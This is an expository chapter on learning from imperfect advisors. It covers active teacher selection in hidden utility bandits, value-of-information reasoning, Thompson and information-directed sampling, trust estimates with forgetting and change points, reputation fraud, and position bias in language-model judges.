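The clinic in the last section pays for another test if that test would change its answer often enough, but it can't tell how much the change would help. A system that has possible values for different outcomes can estimate that benefit before it asks. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, called *Active Teacher Selection* (ATS). It is designed for *reward learning*, in which an AI system uses people's judgments to learn what they want, because nobody can write the goal down exactly. The people who give the judgments are its teachers.

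Developers usually collect all the judgments first and treat them as if one person had given them. In three well-known projects that did so, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. ATS instead decides at every step whether to ask a teacher and which one to ask.

### The hidden utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues call the problem a *hidden utility bandit*. As in other bandit problems, the system pulls an arm and gets a reward, but here it never sees the reward. The parts are:

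- *items*, each with a hidden value called its utility;
- *arms*, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities;
- *teachers*, who agree on the utilities but differ in how well they judge them, and each of whom has a *query cost*;
- a rule for choosing which two items a teacher compares (at random, in the paper);
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

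At each step the system either pulls an arm and sees which item comes out, or pays a teacher to say which of two items is better.

In the paper's main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student. The arms are the conferences ICLR, ICML and AAAI, and the items are three types of paper: Application, Benchmark and Theory. The utility of a paper is its relevance to the student's research. The teachers are three professors. They charge nothing, but the student gets no paper on a day when the program asks one of them.

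A teacher with *rationality* β prefers item i to item j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(i) − U(j))))

where U is the utility. A teacher with β = 0 tosses a coin. A higher β means fewer mistakes, and every teacher makes fewer mistakes when the gap between the items is large. The professors have rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. If two types of paper differ by 2, the first professor picks the better one 50% of the time, the second 50.5% and the third practically always.

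### What a question is worth

Suppose ICML publishes only Benchmark papers, with a known utility of 7, and ICLR publishes only Application papers. The program estimates that the utility of Application papers is 8 with 20% probability and 6 with 80% probability. ICLR is therefore worth 6.4 on average, so the program recommends ICML.

In 20% of cases this is a mistake that loses 1 per day, so knowing the truth is worth 0.2 per day on average. One answer from the third professor would reveal it, but the student would miss a paper worth 7 by asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if more than 35 days remain.

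Suppose the only professor available is right 75% of the time on this comparison (a β of about 1.1). If this professor prefers Application papers, the chance that Application papers have a utility of 8 rises to 43%. ICLR is then worth 6.86, still less than ICML. A single answer can't change the recommendation, so it is worth nothing by itself. But a second answer in favour of Application papers would raise the chance to 69% and the value of ICLR to 7.38. If the program asks again only when the first answer favours Application papers, the plan costs 9.45 on average and gains 0.0625 per day, so it is worthwhile if more than about 150 days remain.

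A system that looks only one question ahead would never ask this professor, even with years of questions left. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a bandit with the same structure, where a one-step rule called the knowledge gradient never tries the uncertain option and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. MADDM has the same limitation because it weighs one answer at a time against its fee.

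One-step rules are still common because planning further ahead is hard. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant values a question as if it will act right after the answer. The agent in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) also looks one step ahead when choosing between asking a question and taking a shot in a game. The paper calls this simple and effective in practice, and notes that the general planning problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

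ATS plans several steps ahead by simulation:

1. It keeps many guesses about the utilities and the arms, weighted by how well they fit what it has seen.
2. It simulates sequences of arm pulls and questions, with a separate branch for each item or answer that might come back.
3. At the end of each branch, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming that it will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best.
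4. It takes the action with the highest average total, observes the result and plans again.

ATS needs no separate formula for the value of information, because a question gets a high total only if the simulated answers lead to better choices of arm later. The third step matters for the same reason: if the simulated program picked arms at random after receiving an answer, the answer could not improve its choices. Freedman and colleagues found that random choices at this stage gave worse results.

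The discount factor γ determines how much future days count. With γ = 0.99, which Freedman and colleagues used, all future days together count as much as 99 days at today's value. The third professor's answer is then worth about 20 and costs 7, so the program should ask. Asking the other professor two questions is worth about 6 and costs 9.45, so the program should not ask them.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves the general rule behind these calculations for any choice among a finite number of actions. The value of an answer is the average loss from sticking with the original action after hearing it. If no possible answer would change the action, the value is zero, however much the advisor knows. For example, if a radiologist raises the estimated probability of a disease from 30% to 70%, a hospital that treats above 50% changes its decision,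 but one that treats above 83% does not.

Shah and colleagues tested this with an X-ray model and five radiologists who had read the same 500 chest X-rays. In the 10% of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value 11% of the time when the threshold for treatment was 1/2, and 97% of the time when it was 5/6. A hospital that sends the most disputed scans for review could therefore waste nearly all of its radiologists' review time. However, these figures are for one reader at a time, and two readers who agree might change a decision that neither could change alone.

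### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling picks an option only when it looks best in a draw. In a hidden utility bandit, asking a teacher is one of the options, but it gives no reward by itself. As long as every paper has some value to the student, any draw ranks at least one conference above asking, so Thompson sampling never chooses to ask.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) works out the consequences in a similar problem. Each arm produces one of two outcomes with an unknown probability, and a person has an unknown preference between the outcomes. Both unknowns start at Beta(1, 1), and each question to the person reduces the reward by 1. Jeon and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling never asks and keeps choosing arms at random forever. With 16 arms, the best arm earns about 0.80 per round on average and a random one earns 0.50,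 so the system loses about 0.30 per round.

Asking a lot of questions first and then stopping also leads to large losses. In simulations with 16 arms, Jeon and Van Roy tried exploration periods of 3,200 and 16,000 rounds, with questions asked in half of the rounds. By the averages above, exploration alone loses about 3,400 in the shorter period and 17,000 in the longer one. Even so, the system often failed to identify the best arm, and it had no way to correct the mistake after the exploration period.

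*Information-directed sampling* (IDS), the method that Russo and Van Roy proposed, takes account of what each action would teach. In each round it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

(expected loss in this round)² / (expected information about which action is best)

where information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the earlier example from Russo and colleagues, where an extra option reveals which of the others pays out, the ratio is about 17.5 for trying one of 100 ordinary options and 0.2 for the revealing one. IDS chooses the revealing option and loses about 1 in total, while Thompson sampling loses 49.5 on average.

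The gap can be just as large in less artificial problems. Suppose one ingredient out of 1,024 works and a single trial can test any mixture. Thompson sampling tests one ingredient at a time, because only a pure dose of the right one could be best, so it may need up to 1,024 trials. IDS tests a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time and needs 10. In an ordinary bandit, where you learn about an option by trying it, the two methods have regret bounds of the same order. The difference matters when the most informative action would otherwise be a poor choice, as asking a teacher always is.

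IDS also ignores facts that don't affect the choice. For example, a shop that can show a customer its whole catalogue has no reason to learn the customer's second favourite product.

In Jeon and Van Roy's simulations, the regret of IDS grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T. Their proof guarantees only that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4). With 16 arms, that bound falls below Thompson sampling's loss only after about four trillion rounds, so the simulations are the more useful evidence. IDS takes much less computation than a plan over many steps, but it doesn't account for how much time is left. In the conference example, it would sometimes ask the 75% professor even with ten days to go.

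### Twenty recommendation tasks

Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with five other algorithms. Three had fixed exploration periods of 50, 100 or 200 steps, during which they chose at random between recommending a conference and asking a professor. These three then estimated the utilities and recommended the same conference for the rest of the run. The other two acted at random throughout, and one of them never asked a professor.

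ATS earned the highest average discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the versions that explored for 100 and 200 steps, while asking fewer questions at the start. It also kept asking occasionally, so it could still correct its estimates late in a run.

Part of this advantage comes from the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87% of the total weight. A program that uses half of those steps to ask questions gives up about 43% of the reward it could have earned, whatever it learns. A longer exploration period would look better in a system that weighted every step equally.

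A bigger problem is that the rivals with fixed periods had to learn from the second professor, whose answers are barely better than coin flips. In 200 steps they got about 100 answers, or 33 for each pair of paper types. The paper's formula turns the share of answers in favour of an item into a utility gap. With β = 0.01 and 33 answers, the standard error of that gap is about 35, while the utilities in the paper's example are only 6 and 8. These rivals still recommended the best conference about twice as often as blind choice did, which is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

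ATS could ask the third professor at any time, so the comparison mixes the benefit of good timing with the benefit of a much better teacher. It omits an obvious baseline, a program with a short exploration period that asks only the third professor.

Another comparison does isolate the choice of teacher. Freedman and colleagues ran a version of ATS that decided when to ask but got a random professor each time, as a company might send questions to a pool of annotators. It earned less and recommended all three conferences about equally often. Two out of three of its questions went to professors who knew almost nothing, so it gave up three days of recommendations for each useful answer instead of one. Choosing the teacher clearly matters when the teachers differ this much, but the gain would be smaller among annotators who are all correct 70% to 80% of the time.

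When Freedman and colleagues added fees and raised them, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### A vaccine trial that does better without tests

The second application is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are the patient's symptoms: none, a cough or a fever. Symptoms that are more likely to mean COVID-19 have a lower utility. The "teachers" are three kinds of test:

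| Test | Price | Cost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.06 |
| antigen test | $42 | 2.10 |
| RT-PCR test | $62 | 3.10 |

Freedman and colleagues priced the survey at ten minutes of a patient's time, valued at the US federal minimum wage. They multiplied all the prices by 0.05 to put them on the same scale as the utilities.

ATS needed few tests to identify Vaccine A as the most effective. The methods with fixed exploration periods also identified it but spent too much on testing. However, the program that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than ATS, although it learned nothing about which vaccine worked.

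Freedman and colleagues count this as a success for ATS because the trial has two goals, to reduce infections during the trial and to find the best vaccine. But the reward that ATS maximises doesn't include finding the best vaccine. An exact planner could also have chosen never to test, so its reward, averaged over all the situations it considers possible, would be at least as high as the random program's. It can still do worse on a single task, for example if the vaccines turn out to differ too little for testing to be worthwhile. The approximate search could also have lowered the reward, since this problem has five times as many states as the conference problem.

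If a trial is meant to choose a vaccine for the public, the reward should include what happens after the trial. With γ = 0.99, a patient vaccinated after step 1,000 counts for less than one twenty-thousandth as much as the first patient. A large reward for recommending the right vaccine at the end would give the planner a reason to run tests.

The tests also fit the model of a teacher poorly. Freedman and colleagues derived each test's rationality only from its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, so two tests with the same sensitivity get the same rationality even if one produces many more false positives.

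### Can a noisier teacher be more informative?

The third professor always says that Application papers are better than Benchmark papers, whether the gap in utility is 2 or 4. A less rational teacher makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the program can infer the size of the gap from the share of mistakes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a less rational teacher can therefore be more informative. Freedman and colleagues apply the argument to the second professor. In their example, the program needs to know more than which type is better, because it should recommend ICLR if Application papers have a utility of 8 and ICML if they have a utility of 6.

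The argument is sound, but the second professor is a bad example of it. The table shows how often teachers of different rationality pick the better item, and how many answers it takes before the difference between the two rates equals two standard errors:

| Rationality | Right at a gap of 2 | Right at a gap of 4 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 415 |
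| 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 35 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 41 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 227 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | beyond any practical number |

If the program spent all 1,000 steps of a run asking the second professor about the same two types of paper, it could tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 4 with 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The third professor makes a mistake at a gap of 2 about once in 10⁴³ answers. The program can't measure the gap by asking either of them, but it could do so with a few weeks of daily questions to a professor with a rationality between 0.5 and 1.

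Barnett and colleagues' results fit this. They simulated 21 teachers with rationalities from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants, and their system always asked the teacher whose next answer would improve its estimates the most. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher. At first the system chose highly rational teachers, who quickly show which restaurant features are good. As its estimates became more certain, it moved to less rational ones to learn how much each feature matters. A rationality of about 1 was best when the system was already fairly sure which item was better, but more rational teachers were more useful when it was very uncertain or had no idea which was better.

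The benefit depends on the formula for mistakes. Suppose a teacher makes careless mistakes 12% of the time, regardless of the gap between the items. A system that assumes a rationality of 1 would infer a gap of 2 for every pair. Real mistakes probably come from both difficulty and carelessness, and a system has to separate the two before it can use mistakes to measure the gap.

Asking a different question can also be better than asking a noisier teacher. If the third professor knew what each conference publishes, the program could ask which conference is better for the student. The hidden utility bandit doesn't allow this because teachers can compare only single items.

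### Trust that the planner doesn't learn

ATS fixes every teacher's rationality at the start and updates only its beliefs about the utilities and the arms, so a surprising answer never changes the rationality it assigns to the teacher.

If ATS assumes the wrong rationality for a teacher, it can reach badly wrong conclusions. Suppose it assumes a rationality of 50 for a teacher who is right 90% of the time about two papers that differ by 2. The teacher prefers the better paper nine times and the worse one once. ATS would conclude that the papers are equally good, because equal papers would produce these ten answers with a probability of about 0.001, while a teacher with a rationality of 50 would make even one such mistake with a probability below 10⁻⁴³. A system that could revise its estimate of the teacher's rationality would more sensibly conclude that the teacher sometimes makes mistakes.

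Freedman and colleagues offer a separate way to estimate rationality beforehand. If a teacher picks the better of two items with probability P, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (utility gap)

If a teacher is right 88% of the time, the product of the teacher's rationality and the gap between the two items is 2. The rationality could be 1 and the gap 2, or the rationality could be 0.5 and the gap 4. If several teachers compare the same two items, the gap is the same for all of them, so the system learns how their rationalities compare, but it can't learn the actual values without knowing the gap for at least one pair.

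The test of the method used two simulated teachers with rationalities of 0.01 and 1, took 1,000 steps of random actions, and scaled the higher estimate to 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to rank these two teachers, but the error is 25 times the weaker teacher's true rationality. With an estimate of 0.25 and a gap of 2, ATS would treat that teacher as right 62% of the time instead of 50.5%. The 1,000 steps are also as long as a whole run of the conference problem, and the results for ATS don't account for them.

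The planner could instead treat a teacher's rationality as unknown, as a planner in the next section does with an advisor's reliability. Freedman and colleagues mention this option but say it makes the problem harder to solve. With this change, ATS could benefit from testing a teacher, which it can't do now.

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that plays a bandit alongside an expert and sees the expert's results, but not which arms the expert chose. In each round, the learner chooses to learn from either its own result or the expert's, depending on which it expects to be more informative about the best arm. To allow for a bad expert, it keeps a joint belief about the arms and how often the expert pulls each one, so it learns how much to trust the expert within the same model.

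In one test, the expert chose the best arm half the time and a random arm otherwise. A learner that assumed the expert was always right kept losing heavily because it mistook the results of poor arms for those of the best one. A learner that modelled the expert learned that the expert was unreliable and relied on its own results, so it gained little from the expert but avoided these losses. An expert who deliberately acts as if the situation were different can do more harm, leaving a trusting learner certain of the wrong answer.

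Unlike ATS, this learner sees its own rewards and can check the expert against them. In a hidden utility bandit, pulling an arm reveals which item came out but not its utility. Even if ATS treated teachers' rationality as unknown, it could judge a teacher only by whether the teacher's answers are consistent with each other and with those of other teachers, so teachers who share a mistake would still look reliable.

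## An advisor whose reliability changes

Unlike ATS, the planning agent in *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) learns how good its advisor is and allows for the advisor to get better or worse. An advisor's reliability can easily change in practice, for example when the operator guiding a search robot gets tired.

### A suggestion as evidence

The advisor, called the *suggester*, recommends actions such as "go north". The agent doesn't have to obey, but it treats each suggestion as evidence about what it can't see. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) introduced this idea with the example of a pilot who knows there is another aircraft to the left. If air traffic control recommends a left turn anyway, the pilot should suspect a worse danger ahead, such as high ground.

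To draw such conclusions, the agent needs to know how likely each suggestion is in each possible situation. It assumes that

P(suggester recommends action a in situation s) ∝ exp(λ × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent would expect after taking action a in situation s. The number λ is the suggester's rationality, as in the formula for ATS's teachers. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 1 recommends the best one 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 nearly always does.

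The agent considers five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and keeps a probability for every combination of situation and λ. After each step it updates them all by Bayes' rule:

new belief in (s′, λ′) ∝ P(own observation | s′) × P(suggestion | s′, λ′) × Σ P(s′, λ′ | s, λ) × old belief in (s, λ)

The sum runs over all the old combinations and allows for changes in the world and in the suggester since the last step.

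Suppose a stationary target is either to the left or to the right, and going the correct way is worth 1 more than going the wrong way. The suggester is equally likely to have λ = 0, in which case it chooses at random, or λ = 2, in which case it is right 88% of the time. The agent's own sensor gives a probability of 0.90 that the target is to the left.

| Suggestion | Chance that the target is on the left | Chance that λ = 2 |
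|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "left" | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| "right" | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The agent scores the suggester against an inferred outcome, its own belief about the target. If it had no idea where the target was, a suggestion would still shift that belief, but the probability that λ = 2 would stay at 0.50.

Suppose the suggester says "right" and the agent then finds the target there. The chance that λ = 2 rises from 0.28 to 0.64. This is retrospective recalibration without a log of old answers, because the agent had kept open the possibility that the target was on the right, together with what that would imply about the suggester. This method needs a belief over five times as many hidden combinations, whereas Beta counts need two numbers per advisor.

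### Paying for suggestions

In one version of the system, the agent receives a suggestion at every step. In the other, it has to ask for one, and asking is an action it can plan. The method first solves the problem without this action, which gives the values Q and therefore the probability of each suggestion. It then adds the action and solves the problem again. Under the resulting plan, the agent asks when the expected benefit to later actions exceeds the penalty for asking. The method can also cap the number of requests by making the number remaining part of the state, so that the agent saves them for when they matter.

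Their main test is a game called Tag, in which the agent chases an opponent that it can see only when both are in the same square. Each move costs 1, a successful tag earns 10 and a failed one costs 10, with later rewards discounted. These are the average rewards per chase when suggestions arrive at every step:

| Agent | True λ = 1 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
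| follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| knows the true λ | −8.0 | −4.9 | −2.8 |
| learns λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

Learning λ works almost as well as knowing it. The first column also shows that poor advice can be valuable. Following it blindly is worse than having no advice, but an agent that weights it correctly gains 2.7 per chase.

When the learning agent had to ask for suggestions and they were random, it soon stopped asking. It asked 0.33 times per chase and scored −11.3, compared with −10.8 for an agent that never asked. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 21.6 times and scored −15.0. With a true λ of 5, the learning agent asked 3.2 times and scored −7.4. With a true λ of 1, it asked 5.3 times and scored −11.0, slightly worse than the agent that never asked.

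In RockSample, a robot looks for valuable rocks, and each request for advice lowers its score by 1. The learning agent never asked, even when the suggester was excellent, so it couldn't learn how good the suggester was. Asmar and Kochenderfer call this rational, and it may be over a single trip. But an agent that assumed λ = 5 scored 11.8 with the best suggester, compared with 10.2 for one without advice. With the prior from one of the Tag tests, finding out how good the suggester is would add about 0.5 per trip on average, which would make up for the points lost on four test questions within about eight trips.

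### Allowing for change

Asmar and Kochenderfer let reliability vary by giving the suggester a fixed chance at every step of switching to one of the other four values of λ. They set this chance to 5% in their tests. Without new suggestions, the agent's belief drifts back towards treating all five values as equally likely. Its distance from that state is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 × 5/4 = 0.9375 at each step, so it halves in about 11 steps.

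They tested this in Tag by changing the suggester's quality during a run. When the quality fell, the agent that allowed for switching soon returned to nearly its best possible performance. The one that assumed a constant λ took much longer, because its belief had become almost certain. The same happened when each agent could ask only once per chase, but both did worse than an agent without advice while the suggestions were poor. A chase lasted about 32 steps, so only 13% of what the switching agent had learned from one answer was left by the next. That agent's average estimate of λ stayed near 3.6, the mean of the five values.

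With a random suggester that never improves, the switching agent asked 5.75 times per chase instead of 0.33, because it kept drifting back towards believing that the advice might be good. A 5% chance of a switch per step implies more than one switch per chase, far too many for a suggester whose quality lasted several chases at a time. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest a lower rate, or a model that links switches to events such as a change of operator.

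Another test used a suggester that doesn't fit the formula. It gave a direction only when the opponent was within two squares of certain walls and the agent wasn't. The switching agent scored −7.35, well above the −10.8 without advice. No person gave advice in any of these tests, so they don't show how well the formula fits human mistakes.

### Forgetting old answers

A system can get a similar fading effect with nothing more than two counts. Jøsang and Ismail suggest multiplying both of an advisor's old counts by a *forgetting factor* φ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome:

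new count = φ × old count + new outcome

The flat prior stays outside this calculation, so a fully forgotten record returns to Beta(1, 1).

Suppose an advisor is right on 90 of 100 questions and then on 8 of the next 20. Counting every answer equally gives Beta(99, 23) and a trust estimate of 0.81, about twice the current reliability of 0.4. Discounting with φ = 0.9, and assuming the mistakes are spread evenly, the first 100 answers leave counts of 9 right and 1 wrong. Over the next 20 answers, these counts shrink to 1.1 right and 0.1 wrong, while the new answers add 3.5 right and 5.3 wrong. The trust estimate is then (1 + 4.6)/(2 + 10) = 0.47.

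Discounting old answers means the system can never be sure of any advisor. The counts can't add up to more than 1/(1 − φ), which is ten answers when φ = 0.9, so even an advisor who is always right never gets a trust estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92.

Thompson sampling therefore never stops exploring. If two advisors have constant reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and φ = 0.9, their typical records are Beta(10, 2) and Beta(7, 5). With these records, the weaker advisor gets the higher draw 7% of the time, however long the system runs. This loses more than 200 correct answers over 10,000 questions. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of about 9 for a method that doesn't forget.

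### When forgetting improves the estimate

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out when this drawback is worth accepting. Their first example shows how strongly the trust estimate reacts to a recent outcome when the decay factor is low. After five good outcomes followed by a bad one, plain counting gives an estimate of 0.75, but a factor of 0.5 gives just under 0.5.

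They then model an advisor as a system with several hidden states, each with its own success rate, that switches between states at random. This is called a *hidden Markov model*. For any such model, they derive a formula for the average squared gap between the Beta estimate and the true probability that the next outcome is good. Their main example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Putting numbers into the formula for this example gives the following typical errors (the square root of the average squared gap):

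| Average time between changes | Best factor | Error with the best factor | Error with 0.9 | Error without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 answers | 1 (no forgetting) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 answers | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100 answers | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 answers | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Forgetting helps a great deal when the advisor stays in one state for a while. It does harm when the advisor changes almost every time, because the long-run average then predicts the next answer better than the last few answers do. It also does harm when the advisor never changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only for fairly stable advisors, and that the choice of factor is critical. In this example, though, a factor of 0.9 is reasonable when the advisor gives 100 to 1,000 answers between changes.

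### Guarantees for Thompson sampling

The formula covers estimates for a single advisor. A system that chooses among several also has to notice when an advisor it no longer consults has improved. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) therefore shrink the counts of every option each round, including those the system didn't choose. An ignored advisor's posterior widens until the system draws a high value for it and consults it again. Once the advisor's record has faded completely, its draw beats that of an established rival at Beta(10, 2) 17% of the time. Raj and Kalyani didn't prove a regret bound for this method.

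Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved one for a version that uses normal distributions instead of Beta distributions. If reliabilities change abruptly B times in T rounds, a factor of

φ = 1 − √(B/T)

keeps regret to the order of √(TB), apart from logarithmic terms. For one change every 100 rounds, the rule gives a factor of 0.90, close to the 0.87 in the table. Its constants are useless for practical purposes, since one of them is e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

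Another way to forget is to count only the last τ rounds and ignore everything older. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, analyse this method with ordinary Beta posteriors, and correct errors in an earlier proof. The number of questions that go to a weaker advisor is at most of the order of

Bτ + T ln τ / (Δ²τ)

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best advisor and any other, measured in rounds whose window contains no change. The first term counts the τ rounds after each change, when the window still contains outdated answers. The second is the cost of exploring with a short memory. A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best compromise is a window proportional to √(T ln T / B). For 10,000 questions and four changes, √(T ln T / B) is about 150. Regret is then of the order of √(BT ln T) if the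 gap stays fixed.

This is much worse than the logarithmic regret possible with advisors whose reliability is constant, but it can't be improved much. Qi and colleagues cite Garivier and Moulines's proof that regret of order √T is unavoidable when reliabilities can change abruptly.

Fiandri and colleagues simulated ten options over 50,000 rounds, during which the best option changed three times. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best until the first change and then fell behind. The sliding-window version, with a window of about 2,900 rounds, had the lowest regret from early in the second phase onwards. With a window of only nine rounds, which gives roughly the same memory as a factor of 0.9, it explored far too much.

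Someone has to choose the window or factor in advance, usually by guessing how often changes occur. Some other methods discard old answers only when they detect a change, but several of these can miss small changes. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (2026) takes a more conservative approach and lets Thompson sampling leave an established option only when the evidence is strong. This limits how often noise alone makes it switch. In a comparison of 17 methods, the method's average rank was 9.72, about the middle, and it doesn't yet have a regret guarantee for changing rewards.

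The guarantees for forgetting require that outcomes be observed and that advisors' reliabilities change independently of what the system does. An advisor who wants to exploit the system's trust breaks the second condition.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Jøsang and Ismail describe an attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the three men involved had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. CBS News reported that prosecutors charged them with using more than 40 user names to raise the bids in hundreds of auctions. In *the bidding game*, Dobrzynski found a circle of accounts that regularly bid on one another's items, rarely won, and left one another favourable feedback. eBay cancelled the sale after discovering that the seller had bid on the painting, according to Antiques Trade Gazette's *ebay test case over bid to drive up prices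 online*, though Jøsang and Ismail write that the buyer grew suspicious.

Forgetting does nothing to prevent such a fraud, because until the fraud there is no bad behaviour for the system to notice. The table shows the trust estimate for a seller who completes 100 honest sales, commits one fraud, and then goes back to honest sales:

| Forgetting factor | Just before the fraud | Just after | After ten more honest sales |
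|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A lower factor makes a seller's rating fall further after a fraud, but by then the victim has lost the money. The rating also recovers sooner, and with a factor of 0.5, ten small honest sales restore it almost completely. A lower factor also lowers the rating before the fraud, but this doesn't protect buyers, because every seller with a perfect record gets the same rating.

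The deeper problem is that a $20 sale and a $135,805 sale count equally as evidence. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the deal. At one unit per $1,000, a hundred honest $20 sales add up to only two units, so the seller starts the big sale with a trust estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.99. The fraud then lowers it to 0.02. But value weighting also makes inventing large sales between accomplices more rewarding, so the system has to check that the buyers are genuine.

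*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses when someone gains by exploiting a reputation for honesty. Suppose a seller makes $5 on each honest sale and has a 1% chance of leaving the market after each one. The future honest sales are worth about $500, so a fraud that earns more than this is tempting even if it ends the seller's career. The buyer's best protection is therefore to limit what the seller can gain from a single fraud. In the model in *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the stakes start small and grow over time when the two sides' interests may conflict strongly. Small early stakes limit the loss if the advisor turns out to be dishonest, but a patient advisor can still wait until the stakes are larger before cheating.

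A cheat can also exploit the time it takes for news to spread. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, found that this works well for someone who is about to leave the market. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, report that researchers often test trust systems only against agents that cheat at random. Good results in such tests are little evidence that a system can handle an agent that chooses when to cheat.

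Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent has the same weakness. It assumes that the suggester shares its goals, and in their tests the chance of a switch is the same at every step. But their general formula allows this chance to depend on the situation, so a designer could make a switch more likely when the stakes are high. The agent would then become more cautious before a large decision, without waiting for a bad outcome.

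### Which old advice to re-score

Forgetting gradually discounts all old answers, whether or not anything changed. The system can do better if it finds the *change point*, where the advisor's reliability changed. In the earlier example, reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after 100 answers. Each later answer multiplies the odds in favour of the change by about 2.1 on average, so ten answers multiply them by about 1,800. Starting a new record at the change point gives Beta(9, 13) after 20 answers and a trust estimate of 0.41, which is closer to the true 0.4 than the 0.47 from forgetting.

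When the system sees the correct answers, it needs only the new record. When it scores advisors against inferred outcomes, it also has to review the verdicts it reached after the change, because it was still giving the advisor too much weight. In the pooling example, an advisor at 0.9 who said "yes" prevailed over two at 0.6 who said "no". With the first advisor at 0.4, the probability of "yes" is 0.23, so the verdict changes to "no" and the other two advisors should get credit instead of blame.

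The system should keep the verdicts from before the change. The advisor was right 90% of the time then, and re-scoring those answers with a reliability of 0.4 would overturn many correct verdicts and damage the other advisors' records. The system therefore needs to record the date of each answer and keep a separate trust estimate for each period.

A discovered fraud may require a longer review. The feedback on the eBay sellers' honest sales was accurate, but it revealed little about how they would behave when a large sum was at stake. The praise they gave each other was never evidence of reliability, so the system should remove it from their records back to the first rating.

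## Language-model judges with systematic biases

An advisor's reliability can change over time, as in the last section, but it can also depend on how a question is presented. Companies often use one language model to judge another's work. The judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, and others favour the second.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns about biased language-model judges and human raters from the same stream of comparisons, without being given any correct verdicts. It estimates how strongly each judge favours answers in one position, so that it can separate this preference from the judge's assessment of the answers.

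### Why one reliability number is too little

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when that answer comes first, but only 45% of the time when it comes second. If both cases are equally common, the judge is right 70% of the time. A Beta count would settle on 0.70 and treat the errors as random noise, but the verdicts differ a lot in value:

| Verdict | Chance that it is right | Chance according to the Beta count |
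|---|---|---|
| "the first answer is better" | 63% | 70% |
| "the second answer is better" | 90% | 70% |
| the same answer wins in both orders | 94% | 84% |

Pooling judges makes the problem worse. Suppose 25 judges like this one read the answers in the same order and are otherwise independent. The majority is nearly always right when the better answer comes first, but only 31% of the time when it comes second. Its overall accuracy is 65%, lower than a single judge's. If the judges' errors were random, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

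Such biases can be large. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A reversal suggests that the verdict is unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer 47–51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while stable verdicts matched it 60–69% of the time.

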